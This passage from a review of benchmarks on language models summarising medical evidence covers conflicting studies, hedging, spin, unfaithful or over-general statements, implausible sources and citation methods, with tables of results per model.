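Eight models did three tasks:

- naming the evidence state;
- writing a short answer with its sources, reasons and limitations, which a judge scored on how well it handled the evidence;
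- reaching the same main conclusion as the reference.

The judge was a language model that scored another model's output. For the two answering tasks, the researchers also ran a version in which the model received the correct evidence state and the rule for handling it.

On average, the models recognised 80.5% of compatible sets but only 50.6% of substantive conflicts and 47.8% of apparent ones. They mislabelled 34.9% of substantive conflicts as apparent and 29.7% of apparent conflicts as compatible. In a summary, the first error would wrongly attribute an unexplained disagreement to the dose or type of patient, and the second would hide that the studies disagree.

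Models appeared to do much better at answering questions about apparent conflicts, and the stronger ones matched the reference more than 90% of the time. However, the researchers had rewritten these questions to include the relevant condition, such as the cell type, so the model only had to find the abstract that matched. Someone summarising trials has to find the condition first, and the recognition scores suggest that models often miss it.

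The models scored lowest on questions involving substantive conflicts. They agreed with the reference on only 4% to 34% of these questions, even when given the correct state and explicitly told to choose one conclusion. Another model then classified the failures, and the table below converts its percentages into numbers of answers.

| Model (780 substantive conflicts each) | Agreed with the reference | Chose a different conclusion that a source supports | Gave no preferred conclusion | Other failures |
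|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 264 | 216 | 163 | 137 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 149 | 180 | 251 | 200 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 105 | 125 | 426 | 124 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96 | 65 | 540 | 79 |
| MedGemma-27B | 83 | 53 | 563 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75 | 87 | 523 | 95 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 58 | 54 | 584 | 84 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 32 | 35 | 668 | 45 |
| All models | 862 | 815 | 3,718 | 845 |

Of the 5,376 valid answers that failed, 69% gave no preferred conclusion and only 1.5% involved misreading. The models mostly got each abstract's findings right but listed them side by side, much like the poor summary of the compression trials.

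Instructions to commit raised the share of answers that made the required choice from 6.3% to 17.1%, but agreement with the reference rose by only 0.9 points. The answers also became less consistent, and the abstracts supported their claims less often. Of the 862 assisted answers that reached the reference conclusion, 437 (about half) failed at least one check on how they handled the evidence, for example by giving an unsupported reason or omitting a counterargument.

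### How far to trust the low scores

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was annotator, contestant and judge in this experiment, so the same bias could affect the whole benchmark. It ranked only sixth of eight on substantive conflicts, so it did not obviously favour itself. Gemini 3.6 Flash rescored 400 answers with their sources hidden and agreed with DeepSeek's verdict on the main conclusion in 90.5% of cases. Gemini was more lenient on the 144 substantive conflicts in that sample, passing 23.6% against DeepSeek's 14.6%, but the pass rate was low under both judges.

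A second judge does not help if the reference is wrong, because both judges compare the answers with the same reference. The process for setting the reference is weaker. A formula proposed the reference for each conflict by adding strength to a candidate conclusion for every abstract that supported it and subtracting strength for every abstract that opposed it. An original study counted for 0.65 and a review for 0.62, and the journal's ranking added at most 0.02. Because studies and reviews count almost equally, the formula comes close to counting abstracts. It also gives a review, which could be a meta-analysis of many trials, slightly less weight than a single study.

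With two original studies on each side, the formula gives the two conclusions nearly equal scores. Even if one pair appeared in top-ranked journals and the other in unranked ones, the scores would be about 0.501 and 0.499. Even splits are probably common, because the researchers had selected two papers for each direction.

The specialists made the final decisions, and Zhang, Ma and colleagues say that they kept only conflicts in which one conclusion was clearly better supported, for example by a randomised trial against preliminary findings. The process removed many doubtful cases, since only 780 of the 1,500 proposed substantive conflicts passed, compared with 1,440 of 1,500 compatible sets. But the three recorded checks were whether the evidence state was right, whether the answer fitted the question, and whether the evidence supported the answer, so an answer could pass all three even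 if the opposite answer had equally good support.

In one example, the reference links a variant of the MTHFR gene to a higher risk of bowel cancer. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered that the risk was lower, citing a meta-analysis and a review from the supplied abstracts, and was marked wrong. A clinician would need a good reason to favour a single study over a meta-analysis, although a meta-analysis can be misleading, particularly if it pools weak observational studies.

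The totals in the table raise the same doubt. When the models committed to a conclusion that at least one source supported, they agreed with the reference 862 times and disagreed 815 times. That is 51% agreement, about what random guessing would achieve on a question with two possible answers. Current models may be unable to weigh evidence, or the abstracts may often lack the information needed to identify the reference conclusion. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. A third specialist who answered the questions without seeing the reference would have helped. The two specialists' 88% agreement is not a substitute, because they were approving a proposed answer and not choosing one themselves.

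The set-up probably also limited the models' performance. The Qwen models ran with their reasoning mode off, GPT-6.1 Terra with reasoning set to "none" and Gemini 3.6 Flash at its minimal setting. Answers had a limit of about 220 words, with 60 for the main conclusion. Extra reasoning might help a model weigh four conflicting studies. MiniMax-M3.1-Flash kept its default reasoning and still agreed with the reference on only 13.5% of substantive conflicts. Reasoning alone may therefore not be enough, but a comparison between different models can't show this. None of the eight models was among the strongest of late 2026.

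The prompt may also have discouraged weighing, since it prohibited "quality rankings". A reworded version, tested on 100 questions, made clear that comparing study designs was allowed. With the new wording, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B matched the reference on 9 questions instead of 6, a difference well within chance. The confusing wording was therefore not the main cause of the failures, at least for that model.

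### Why extracting the findings first did not help

Zhang, Ma and colleagues tested a version of a staged system, which extracts the facts from each study before writing. In a separate call, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B made a table listing the conditions, outcome, finding and a supporting quotation for each abstract. The model then answered the question using the table and the abstracts. Average agreement with the reference across the four evidence states was 64.9% with the table and 66.4% with the same rules but no table. With the extra step, the model used 2.4 times as many tokens.

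The test used only one model, with reasoning off, and its table had no columns for study design, number of patients or risk of bias, which reviewers following SWiM would use to give one study priority over another. The extraction prompt also told the model not to rank the sources. Such a table helps a writer see that two studies used different cells, but it gives no basis for deciding between two studies that used the same cells. The result is therefore weak evidence about systems such as MetaRigor, whose tables contain patient numbers and risk-of-bias ratings.

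### Too hesitant or too confident

Zhang, Ma and colleagues conclude that models hedge too much, but earlier results suggest that they don't hedge enough. Polzak and colleagues found that models tested on MedEvidence seldom chose "uncertain effect" when the reviewers had, and tended to answer "no difference" instead. The older MS² system claimed a benefit in 19 of 39 cases in which the reviewers had called the evidence insufficient.

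Part of the explanation is that the tasks have different right answers. On MedEvidence, Cochrane's reviewers often judged that the trials were too few or too flawed to support any conclusion, and a model is marked correct for giving the same answer. For the substantive conflicts in the newer benchmark, the scoring instructions require the judge to fail any refusal to choose, "even if scientifically defensible".

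"Insufficient evidence" also has different meanings. In *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, the term covers abstracts that don't answer the question, and six of the eight models handled more than 95% of these cases correctly when given the rule. In MedEvidence, the term also covers trials that address the question but are too weak to settle it. It is easier to notice that an abstract is about something else than to judge that a relevant trial is too small.

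The answer format probably also affects whether a model looks overconfident or seems to hedge. A model that reads each study separately and never weighs them against one another could do both. If it has to pick one of five options after reading three non-significant trials, it will choose "no difference", which looks overconfident. It will describe both sides when writing a paragraph about two positive and two negative studies, which looks like hedging. Giving the same models the same questions in both formats would test this directly.

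The scoring rule strongly affects how the models rank. If undecided answers to the substantive conflicts also counted as correct, Gemini 3.6 Flash would rise from 34% to 55%, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would rise from 4% to 90%, moving from last place to first. That rule would be no better, because a program that always wrote "the evidence is mixed" would score 100%. Still, Qwen's 4% measures how often it committed to the reviewers' choice, not how often it misrepresented the evidence.

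Benchmarks for conflicting web pages can reward the opposite behaviour. *Benchmarking LLM’s Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (Yuan, 2026) scores how completely an answer covers the competing claims and the reasons given for each. The next table compares how two answers would score under different rules, one that sets out both sides and says that the studies do not settle the question, and one that says only that the treatment raises the outcome.

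| Scoring rule | "The studies do not settle it" | "The treatment raises the outcome" |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Ma and colleagues, substantive conflicts | Wrong | Right if the reference chose that side |
| Polzak and colleagues | Right if the reviewers called the effect uncertain | Right if the reviewers found an increase |
| Yuan | Earns credit for each claim and reason it covers | Loses credit for the claims it omits |
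| Yes-or-no questions | Not available as an answer | Right if the answer key says yes |

An evidence summary for clinicians needs to both commit to a conclusion and convey its uncertainty. GRADE's wording lets a writer do both in one sentence, such as "the drug may reduce relapses", and then cite the studies that found otherwise. This would satisfy the rule of Zhang, Ma and colleagues, who accept a chosen conclusion if its uncertainty is stated. When certainty is very low, however, GRADE's template is "the evidence is very uncertain about the effect". A model that wrote this about a substantive conflict would fail under their rule, though Cochrane's reviewers would be right to write it about a few small trials with opposite results.

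Hedging is still a fault when one side is clearly better supported. If a large randomised trial contradicts two pilot studies, a summary that calls the evidence mixed doesn't tell the reader which result is better supported. A better scoring rule would reward wording that fits the strength of the evidence and give credit for a stated reason. This would require a certainty rating for each item, which this benchmark lacks.

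### When two sources give opposite answers

Neither benchmark shows how much the arrangement of the sources affects an answer. Two other groups tested this with a simpler design that doesn't allow hedged answers. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025; published in *npj Digital Medicine* in January 2026) contains 920 items drawn from 81 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee helps with weight loss. Each item has two web pages, one supporting the correct answer and one opposing it. The correct answers come from scientific evidence, so a model can be right even when the page it reads is wrong.

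In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) ran the same items on six small open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the share of correct answers in each study.

| What the model received | GPT-4o (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues) | Average of six open models (Han and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 77.5% | 82.4% |
| Correct page | 97.5% | 91.6% |
| Incorrect page | 64.5% | 42.5% |
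| Both pages, correct one first | 94.5% | 82.5% |
| Both pages, incorrect one first | 81.1% | 71.4% |

The correct answer was "no" for 73.5% of the items, so always answering "no" would have beaten four of the six open models when the incorrect page came first. With the correct page first, the six models did no better on average than with no pages. Conflicting pages cancelled the benefit of retrieval for these models, but not for GPT-4o.

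Reversing the order of the pages changed the answer in 11.4% to 25.2% of cases, depending on the model. All six of Han's models were more accurate when the correct page came first, and so was GPT-4o in the tests by Zhang, Bornet and colleagues. Their other results were less regular. Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better when the correct page came last, and Meditron3-8B, a model fine-tuned on medical text, scored about 80% either way. Small models in a different test, described in the previous section, were usually more accurate when the correct source came last. No single order can therefore protect a system from the problem.

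The pages are consumer web articles, such as one claiming that vaping does no harm, not trial reports. A model might be swayed more or less easily by a poor argument in a chatty article than by a misleading result in a well-written abstract. The order effects are still relevant to evidence summaries, because shuffling trial abstracts also changed some of the conclusions in the Cochrane experiment.

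Han and colleagues also checked whether the models' confidence could help detect these errors. They measured confidence from the probabilities each model gave to "yes" and "no". The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 5.7 points when the models had only the correct page, and 45.6 points when they had only the incorrect one. Contradictory pages did not reliably lower confidence. When the researchers added the correct page in front of an incorrect one, confidence rose in four of the six models.

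Han and colleagues trained a detector to predict when a model would be confidently wrong, and had the system answer only the questions with the lowest predicted risk. When the incorrect page came first and the system answered about half of the questions, accuracy was 10.4 points higher than when it chose questions by the model's confidence alone. With only the incorrect page, the gain was 20.4 points.

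These gains depend on information that a working system would not have. The researchers trained a separate detector for each arrangement of pages, but in practice nobody knows beforehand whether the retrieved sources are right or what order the good ones come in. A detector trained on other arrangements did worse than plain confidence at spotting errors in both of these conditions. The 81 questions also recur across the 920 items, so unless the researchers kept each question entirely in either the training or the test data, the detector could learn which questions a model tends to get wrong.

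A check that takes less work is to run each question with the sources in both orders and have a person review the answers that change. For the six models, this would flag between a ninth and a quarter of such questions. It would miss questions that a model gets wrong in both orders.

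## Statements that the sources do not support

A statement is faithful if the supplied sources support it and factually correct if it is true, so it can be one without the other. A model that accurately repeats an error from a web page makes a faithful but factually incorrect statement, while a model that misreports a correct page makes an unfaithful one.

A statement can be faithful to its sources but incorrect, or correct but unfaithful. The dexmedetomidine study in newborns was published as a randomised trial, but a reviewer later learned that staff had not assigned the babies at random. A summary that called the study randomised would be faithful but incorrect. Suppose instead that a set of abstracts on a blood thinner covers only strokes, and the model adds that the drug raises the risk of bleeding. That is correct, but it is unfaithful because none of the abstracts mentions bleeding.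 A reader who looked for the source would find nothing, and could not tell whether the model had learned it in training or made it up.

Some tests measure only correctness. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* (Wang and Chen, 2026) tested models on 8,530 questions based on Cochrane reviews, without supplying the studies in the main test. GPT-5 answered 67.8% correctly and GPT-4o-mini 60.3%, while always answering "yes" would have scored 60.6%. In one case, GPT-4o-mini answered that anti-clotting drugs do not reduce deaths among patients with leg pain from narrowed arteries, although the reviewers had found a risk ratio for death of 0.76 (0.60 to 0.98). That answer is incorrect, but it can't be judged for faithfulness because the model was given no sources.

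### Kinds of error

A summary can go wrong without inventing anything. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) quotes a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The trial found that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, and did not affect body-mass index. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. The table includes this real example alongside invented examples of other errors.

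| Error | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Invented detail | "A weekly dose of 3 mg worked best" | The trial tested 0.75 and 1.5 mg |
| Reversed direction | "Placebo controlled blood sugar better" | Dulaglutide did better |
| Wrong population | "Dulaglutide controlled blood sugar in adults" | The patients were young people |
| Wrong outcome | "Dulaglutide helped patients lose weight" | Body-mass index did not change |
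| Lost qualifier | "Dulaglutide improves blood sugar in young people with type 2 diabetes" | The result covers only 26 weeks |
| Over-general claim | "An effective and safe treatment option" | The conclusion covers two doses against placebo and does not mention safety |
| Omitted study or harm | The benefit, with no mention of side effects | The reader cannot weigh benefit against harm |
| Inherited spin | "At least as effective as the older drug", copied from an abstract | The trial found no significant difference |

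These errors need different checks. A program can catch an invented dose by searching the source for the number. To find an omission, someone has to read everything the summary left out. Comparing the summary with the abstract's conclusion doesn't reveal inherited spin, because the two match.

*The patient is more dead than alive* (Otmakhova, Verspoor and colleagues, 2022) proposed an early version of this sorting after examining summaries by two models of that period. Judges checked separately whether a summary had the right patients, treatment and outcome, the right direction of effect, and the right strength of claim. A single accuracy score would not show which of these was wrong.

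Summaries often reverse the direction of an effect by mixing up which group received which treatment. Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, tested two models on papers from five scientific fields and found that they identified individual items but swapped their roles and attached numbers to the wrong analysis. A summariser that swapped the placebo and treated groups' results would reverse the direction of effect even if every number were correct.

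The *meta-pipe* software scans its own manuscripts for 12 kinds of overclaiming. Examples include giving advice for all patients with cancer based on a study of one type of breast cancer, drawing conclusions about safety from efficacy data, and claiming "no difference in mortality" based on two trials with 200 patients. These checks are useful, but without validation data, nobody knows how many of these errors the software catches.

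### Over-general summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee had ten models summarise 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals. Some of the models also summarised 100 full medical articles, for 4,900 summaries in total. The researchers called a conclusion generalised if it described a whole category of people without saying how many of them it applied to, reported a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained such a conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries contained one when the researchers asked only for a summary, and when they also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

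| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |

Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more common in every model tested with and without that request, except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested the idea. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

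Experts had also summarised the 100 full articles for the newsletter *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

These figures overstate the problem for evidence summaries because the count largely depends on tense. By the researchers' definition, every statement about a whole category is also in the present tense. For each of the four older models and every prompt, the number of over-generalised summaries equals the number that changed a result from past to present tense. One such change was from "did not result in" extra heartbeats after caffeinated coffee to "does not significantly increase" them. GRADE's recommended sentences, such as "X probably reduces the outcome", are also in the present tense and would count as generalised.

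Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that broad claims can be warranted and that many of those they counted included hedges. They judged summaries against the original wording, which is reasonable for a summary of one paper, but a conclusion from twenty trials is supposed to be more general than any one of them. The comparison with *NEJM Journal Watch* may also partly reflect house style, since leading medical journals prefer the past tense. The dulaglutide summary is still misleading. A count that separated missing doses and time limits from changes of tense would be more useful.

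### Omissions in newer models

In more recent tests, unsupported statements seem to be a smaller problem than omissions. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* compared several models, including GPT-5, with experts reading papers on microbes that may cause cancer. Unsupported statements were infrequent, came mainly from the smaller models, and were mostly misreadings of the text. Omissions were more common, though most reflected a different choice of emphasis. In two cases, GPT-5 and its smallest version failed to recognise that the evidence in a paper met a criterion for causing cancer, although the experts unanimously agreed that it did.

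The same pattern appeared in extraction tests on clinical trials, where models left out results far more often than they made them up. It also appears in summaries of medical records, a different task in which the source is one patient's file. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) report in *OmitEHR* that omissions are now the most common failure in that task.

Checklists often miss omissions. A check designed for *Trial Files*, a service that summarises new trials for clinicians, compares 30 summaries with their abstracts on the number of patients, the population, the treatment, the comparator, the main outcome, blinding and placebo. A summary could pass on all seven and still leave out a serious side effect. Likewise, checking each sentence of the generated cystic fibrosis summary from 2020 would not have revealed that it omitted the reviewers' concern about resistant bacteria.

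### Spin from the source

Some misleading statements are already in the source abstracts. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, cite an analysis that found spin in about 60% of trial abstracts with a non-significant main result. They gave 22 models 30 pairs of abstracts from cancer trials with non-significant main results. Each pair had a version with spin and a neutral rewrite, and the models rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients.

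In one pair of abstracts, cancer progressed at a similar rate under treatment A and comparator B (hazard ratio 0.92, confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14). The spun abstract concluded that A was "at least as effective" and an additional option for patients. The version rewritten without spin concluded that A was not more effective. Spin raised human experts' ratings by 0.71 points and raised the ratings of all 22 models by more.

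The models also passed the spin on when Yun and colleagues had them rewrite each abstract at a ten-year-old's reading level. Three models rated the results, and summaries of the spun versions scored 2.47, 3.59 or 4.32 points higher for benefit, depending on the rating model. No person rated these summaries, and the rating models were themselves susceptible to spin, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The rewrites also changed some facts. In the example, the neutral version added the death rates (35.4% with A, 33.5% with B) and dropped a comparison that slightly favoured A, so part of the difference may come from content rather than tone.

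Models can often recognise spin when asked. On average they classified 67% of the abstracts correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97% correctly. But the models that were good at detecting spin were also influenced by it when they rated the treatment. Yun and colleagues found that prompts could reduce this effect. A staged system can guard against it more simply by extracting the numbers and never showing the authors' conclusions to the model that writes the summary.

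### Why the errors arise

Fine-tuning can itself cause unsupported statements. Reviewers read full papers, and the abstracts often don't support the conclusions they write. Only 13% of the published conclusions that Ha and colleagues screened passed their test of whether a reader could infer them from the abstracts. If a training target mentions a side effect that is missing from the input, training rewards the model for writing it anyway. After thousands of such examples, the model learns to add details that are not in its input. Filtering out these training pairs would help, but it would remove most of the data.

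Prompted models bring prior knowledge to the task. Wang and Chen found that GPT-5 answered 59.1% of questions correctly for the least-cited reviews and 79.1% for the most-cited, so its prior knowledge probably covers famous results better than obscure ones. Models may also accept research claims too readily. *Generics in science communication* found that models rated broad scientific statements higher than laypeople or scientists did, which might explain why models write so many.

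A short conclusion can easily lose doses, time limits and hedges, but models also drop hedges when they don't need to shorten the text. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) tested models on rewording tasks and found that most tended to make claims sound more certain. In one case, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 turned a radiologist's tentative reading into a firm diagnosis. On medical text, the tendency grew by a further 13 to 20 percentage points by the fifth paraphrase. Systems that summarise each study and then summarise the summaries should therefore pass the certainty rating through each step as a separate field.

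Training may also favour clear answers. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier research that found models prioritise being helpful and decisive over expressing uncertainty. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that human raters reward confident answers during training. They note in support that ChatGPT-4.5, then a research preview, over-generalised less than most other new models, but a single model is weak evidence. Wang and Chen saw a similar tendency in the model that wrote their questions from review abstracts. It sometimes played down uncertainty or overlooked a low certainty rating in the abstract.

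Prompts can have the same effect. Ha and colleagues asked for the "single most important and specific takeaway message" and for "affirmative findings". They also asked for essential caveats, but a model summarizing three small, inconclusive trials would have few affirmative findings to report.

### When every source is false

A faithful summariser will write false summaries if its sources are false. For the MedMeta benchmark, Ha and colleagues had a model reverse the findings in every abstract. All seven models in the benchmark then scored about 1 out of 5, and the researchers concluded that models cannot recognise and reject misinformation.

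The score cannot show this, because the judges compared each output with the original, true conclusion, giving 0 to a contradictory conclusion and 1 to a substantially different one. A model that reported the reversed findings perfectly would therefore score about 0 or 1, as these models did, and a model would have had to ignore the abstracts to score 3.

The prompt also told the models to rely strictly on the supplied text and not to introduce outside knowledge. The instructions for the reversal asked for "medically plausible and realistic" findings, so the altered abstracts were meant to contain no visible sign of the change. A model could therefore notice the reversal only by remembering the published result, and mentioning it would have meant disobeying the prompt.

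The researchers could have measured faithfulness directly by also scoring each output against the reversed conclusion. To test scepticism, they could have left some evidence of the tampering, for example by reversing half of the abstracts or by leaving the numbers unchanged under a reversed conclusion, and let the model comment. The test they ran is better evidence that the models follow their sources than that they are gullible.

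Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, ran an experiment in which the false evidence was often obvious. They took 203 questions from MedEvidence and replaced the treatment, in both the question and the trial reports, with one of four things:

- a made-up word, such as "blirbex";
- a real medical treatment, usually for some other condition;
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball or a SIM card;
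- a poison or illegal drug, such as mustard gas or heroin, with "toxic dose" added where an overdose could kill.

GPT-5-mini made the replacements but refused three of the toxic ones, which left 809 altered items. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B, then answered whether the outcome was higher, lower, no different or uncertain.

Without any trial reports, the models answered "uncertain" more often for the altered treatments, so they could partly detect that something was wrong. With the reports, they answered much as they had for the real treatments. Telling them to be sceptical made them answer "uncertain" more often, but for every model the rate was still, on average, less than 13 percentage points higher for the altered treatments than for the real ones. Neither model size nor medical fine-tuning made a consistent difference.

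The important result is that the models responded to heroin and bowling balls in roughly the same way as to the made-up word "blirbex". The results for made-up words are no cause for concern, because the names of new drugs look like made-up words, and a system that refused to summarise trials of an unfamiliar drug would be useless.

Counting "uncertain" answers is also an imperfect way to measure whether models object, because the question asked what the studies showed, and a model could answer "higher" while doubting the studies. Mo and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check the models' reasoning for signs of doubt, and its labels matched human ones in 90% of 70 checked cases. Once models had the trial reports, they rarely said outright that a treatment was implausible. For toxic substances, up to 80% of outputs showed no awareness of the implausibility.

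Models sometimes explained away odd terms. One suggested that "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material. Another calculated the results for "the ladder arm" without comment. Models only occasionally wrote that they had to question the article's reliability, as one did about cocaine in an HIV regimen.

Mo and colleagues studied how this happens inside Qwen2.5-7B, using the word "toaster". They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal representations to tell everyday objects from treatments. After about six mentions of "toaster" in the altered trial reports, the classifier consistently labelled it a treatment. Random medical sentences containing the word did not have this effect. The experiment covers one word in one small model, but it suggests that the model initially represents the toaster as an object and that the trial text then overrides this.

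Two attempted fixes made Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B somewhat more aware of the problem, but the models still tended to accept the evidence. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged suspicious evidence and the answering model received the flag. In the other, the model first answered from its own knowledge and then saw that answer next to the evidence. A safer design would have ordinary code act on the flag by stopping the summary and sending the case to a person, since a model can fail to act on a warning.

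### When to follow the sources and when to object

Mo and colleagues decline to prescribe how models should treat all false evidence, and call the boundary between faithfulness and safety unclear. Headache specialists in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) commented that a summary should not repeat wrong information from its source.

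A model's memory is a poor basis for rejecting what its sources say. In Wang and Chen's test, the model answered no to 706 questions where the reviewers had found that the answer was yes, and made 1,035 errors in the other direction. These published counts fit GPT-4o-mini's scores and not GPT-5's. GPT-5 did better but was still wrong on about a third of the questions. A summariser that overruled its sources whenever they conflicted with its memory would bring many of these errors into the summary.

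The system should base any objection on something a reader can check, and should keep it separate from its report of what the studies found.

| Situation | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| The result is surprising, but nothing else is wrong | Report it, with its certainty |
| The abstract's conclusion is stronger than its numbers | Report the numbers and ignore the conclusion |
| Strong evidence outside the supplied studies disagrees | Report the result, then cite the outside evidence in a separate sentence |
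| The journal has retracted a study | Leave it out and mention that it did so |
| The treatment is a poison or makes no sense | Write no conclusion, give the reason and alert a person |

Toxicity alone is not enough for the last row. Doctors use some dangerous substances as medicines at controlled doses, so a system that stopped at every mention of a poison would block legitimate reviews. Whether a trial makes sense depends on the dose, the route and the condition, which a model could check if it had extracted them into a table.

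## Linking each statement to its sources

Attribution means linking each generated statement to the source passages that support it, usually with a numbered citation. A reader can easily spot an invented dose or a reversed result with the right passage open, but finding that passage takes time because a summary of twenty trials may draw on hundreds of pages.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. A plain reference list helps only with the first. Adequacy depends on the study's design, age and patients, so a trial that fully supports a claim may still be too small or too old to act on.

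Systems use four methods of attribution, and none of them settles all three questions.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model cites as it writes | The source is one that the system supplied, provided software rejects any other | Whether the source supports the sentence, and whether the model used it |
| A program looks for support afterwards | The linked passage exists and resembles the sentence | Whether the passage supports the sentence |
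| The model copies a quotation, and software matches it | The quoted words are in the source | Whether those words cover the whole claim |
| The model's design records which input shaped each word | What kind of source text the word came from | Whether the word is right |

### Citing during writing or afterwards

A model can cite while writing if it receives numbered passages and adds the number of a passage after each claim. Alternatively, it can first write a text without citations, and a search program then finds a passage that matches each sentence.

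*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) compared citing sources while writing with adding citations afterward, using the March 2023 version of ChatGPT on general-knowledge questions. When the model read five passages and cited them as it wrote, the cited passages fully supported about 74% of its statements. When it answered from memory and a program attached the closest passage to each statement, the figure was 27%. Both sets of answers contained almost the same share of the expected facts (40% and 38%), but readers had far less chance of confirming the answers written from memory.

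Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, nevertheless recommend adding citations after writing for medicine and law. They tested eight methods, nearly all on the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. On the questions Gao and colleagues used, the best-developed method of citing afterwards recovered 75% of the reference citations, against 37% for its counterpart that cited during writing. On single factual claims, citing during writing recovered 27% and scored 94% for correctness, while citing afterwards recovered 74% and scored 75%.

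Those last figures are hard to reconcile. Saxena and colleagues define correctness as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and they define recall almost exactly as they define coverage, the share of reference citations recovered. With a recall of 27%, correctness could not exceed 43%, so the two measures must count different things. The methods also differ in more than when they add citations, since the one that did well adding them afterwards also searches for evidence and verifies each citation.

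The more solid finding is that giving the model retrieved passages brought the largest gains in both groups. This fits the earlier ChatGPT result, in which the weaker version wrote without any passages. *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combined the approaches for medical questions by running several rounds of retrieval and citation.

A model can cite a source that supports its statement without having used that source to write it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, estimated that models chose up to 57% of citations to fit an answer they already had. They call a citation "faithful" only if the source both supports the statement and caused the model to make it.

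van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it simple questions twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to start a citation. Much of the decision came from an early step that detected the same name, such as "Uganda", in both the document and the question. The model's internal state at the answer itself was not among the strongest influences. The experiment covers one small model and one-fact questions, so larger models may work differently.

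Matching on names is a poor way to choose sources for evidence summaries. Every abstract in a review names the same drug and disease, so a shared name can't distinguish the trial that supports a sentence from the trials that don't. If the cited passage does support the sentence, a reader may not care how the model chose it. When van Dort and Heuss tested the model on questions that needed several documents, it cited exactly the right set in about 0.1% of 6,808 cases, though strict formatting rules probably explain some of the failures.

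### Quotations that software can match

If a model has to copy the supporting words, a program can search for them in the source. This check takes little computation and no judgement. Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) tested what it adds in *Show Your Work*, using the titles and abstracts of 200 randomised cancer trials. Three models classified each trial as accepting patients with localised disease, metastatic disease (cancer that has spread), both or neither, and could also answer "unclear".

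The models gave only a label in one condition and had to add a quotation in the other. A quotation counted as valid if it appeared in the abstract character for character, apart from spacing. The researchers ran each condition three times per trial. The same three models then rated whether each quotation supported its label, without seeing the abstract.

| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
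|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a usable label, label only | 86.2% | 98.3% | 96.0% |
| Gave a usable label, with quotation | 84.3% | 92.8% | 94.5% |
| F1, label only | 0.910 | 0.933 | 0.828 |
| F1, with quotation | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.777 |
| Runs with an exact quotation | 83.3% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Quotation supports the label, range over three judges | 74–79% | 48–59% | 67–74% |

Asking for a quotation made the models abstain slightly more often. It barely changed the accuracy of two of them, but Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 72.5%. More importantly, the last two rows show that nearly every quotation was genuine, but the judges found that many did not support the label, including about half of Gemini's. One likely reason is that "localised only" means both that patients with localised disease could enrol and that patients with metastatic disease could not, and a single sentence seldom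 shows both.

A label can be wrong even when a genuine quotation supports it. The two human annotators initially disagreed on nine trials. In seven of these, the abstract mentioned only metastatic disease, but the full paper showed that the trial also allowed localised disease. A model that quoted such an abstract and answered "metastatic" would be faithful to its source but factually incorrect. Most of the models' remaining errors were of this kind.

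When Windisch and colleagues kept only the labels that a judge considered supported by the quotations, Claude's F1 rose from 0.777 to between 0.86 and 0.92, depending on the judge. A person would have to handle the quarter to a third of Claude's labels that this filter removed.

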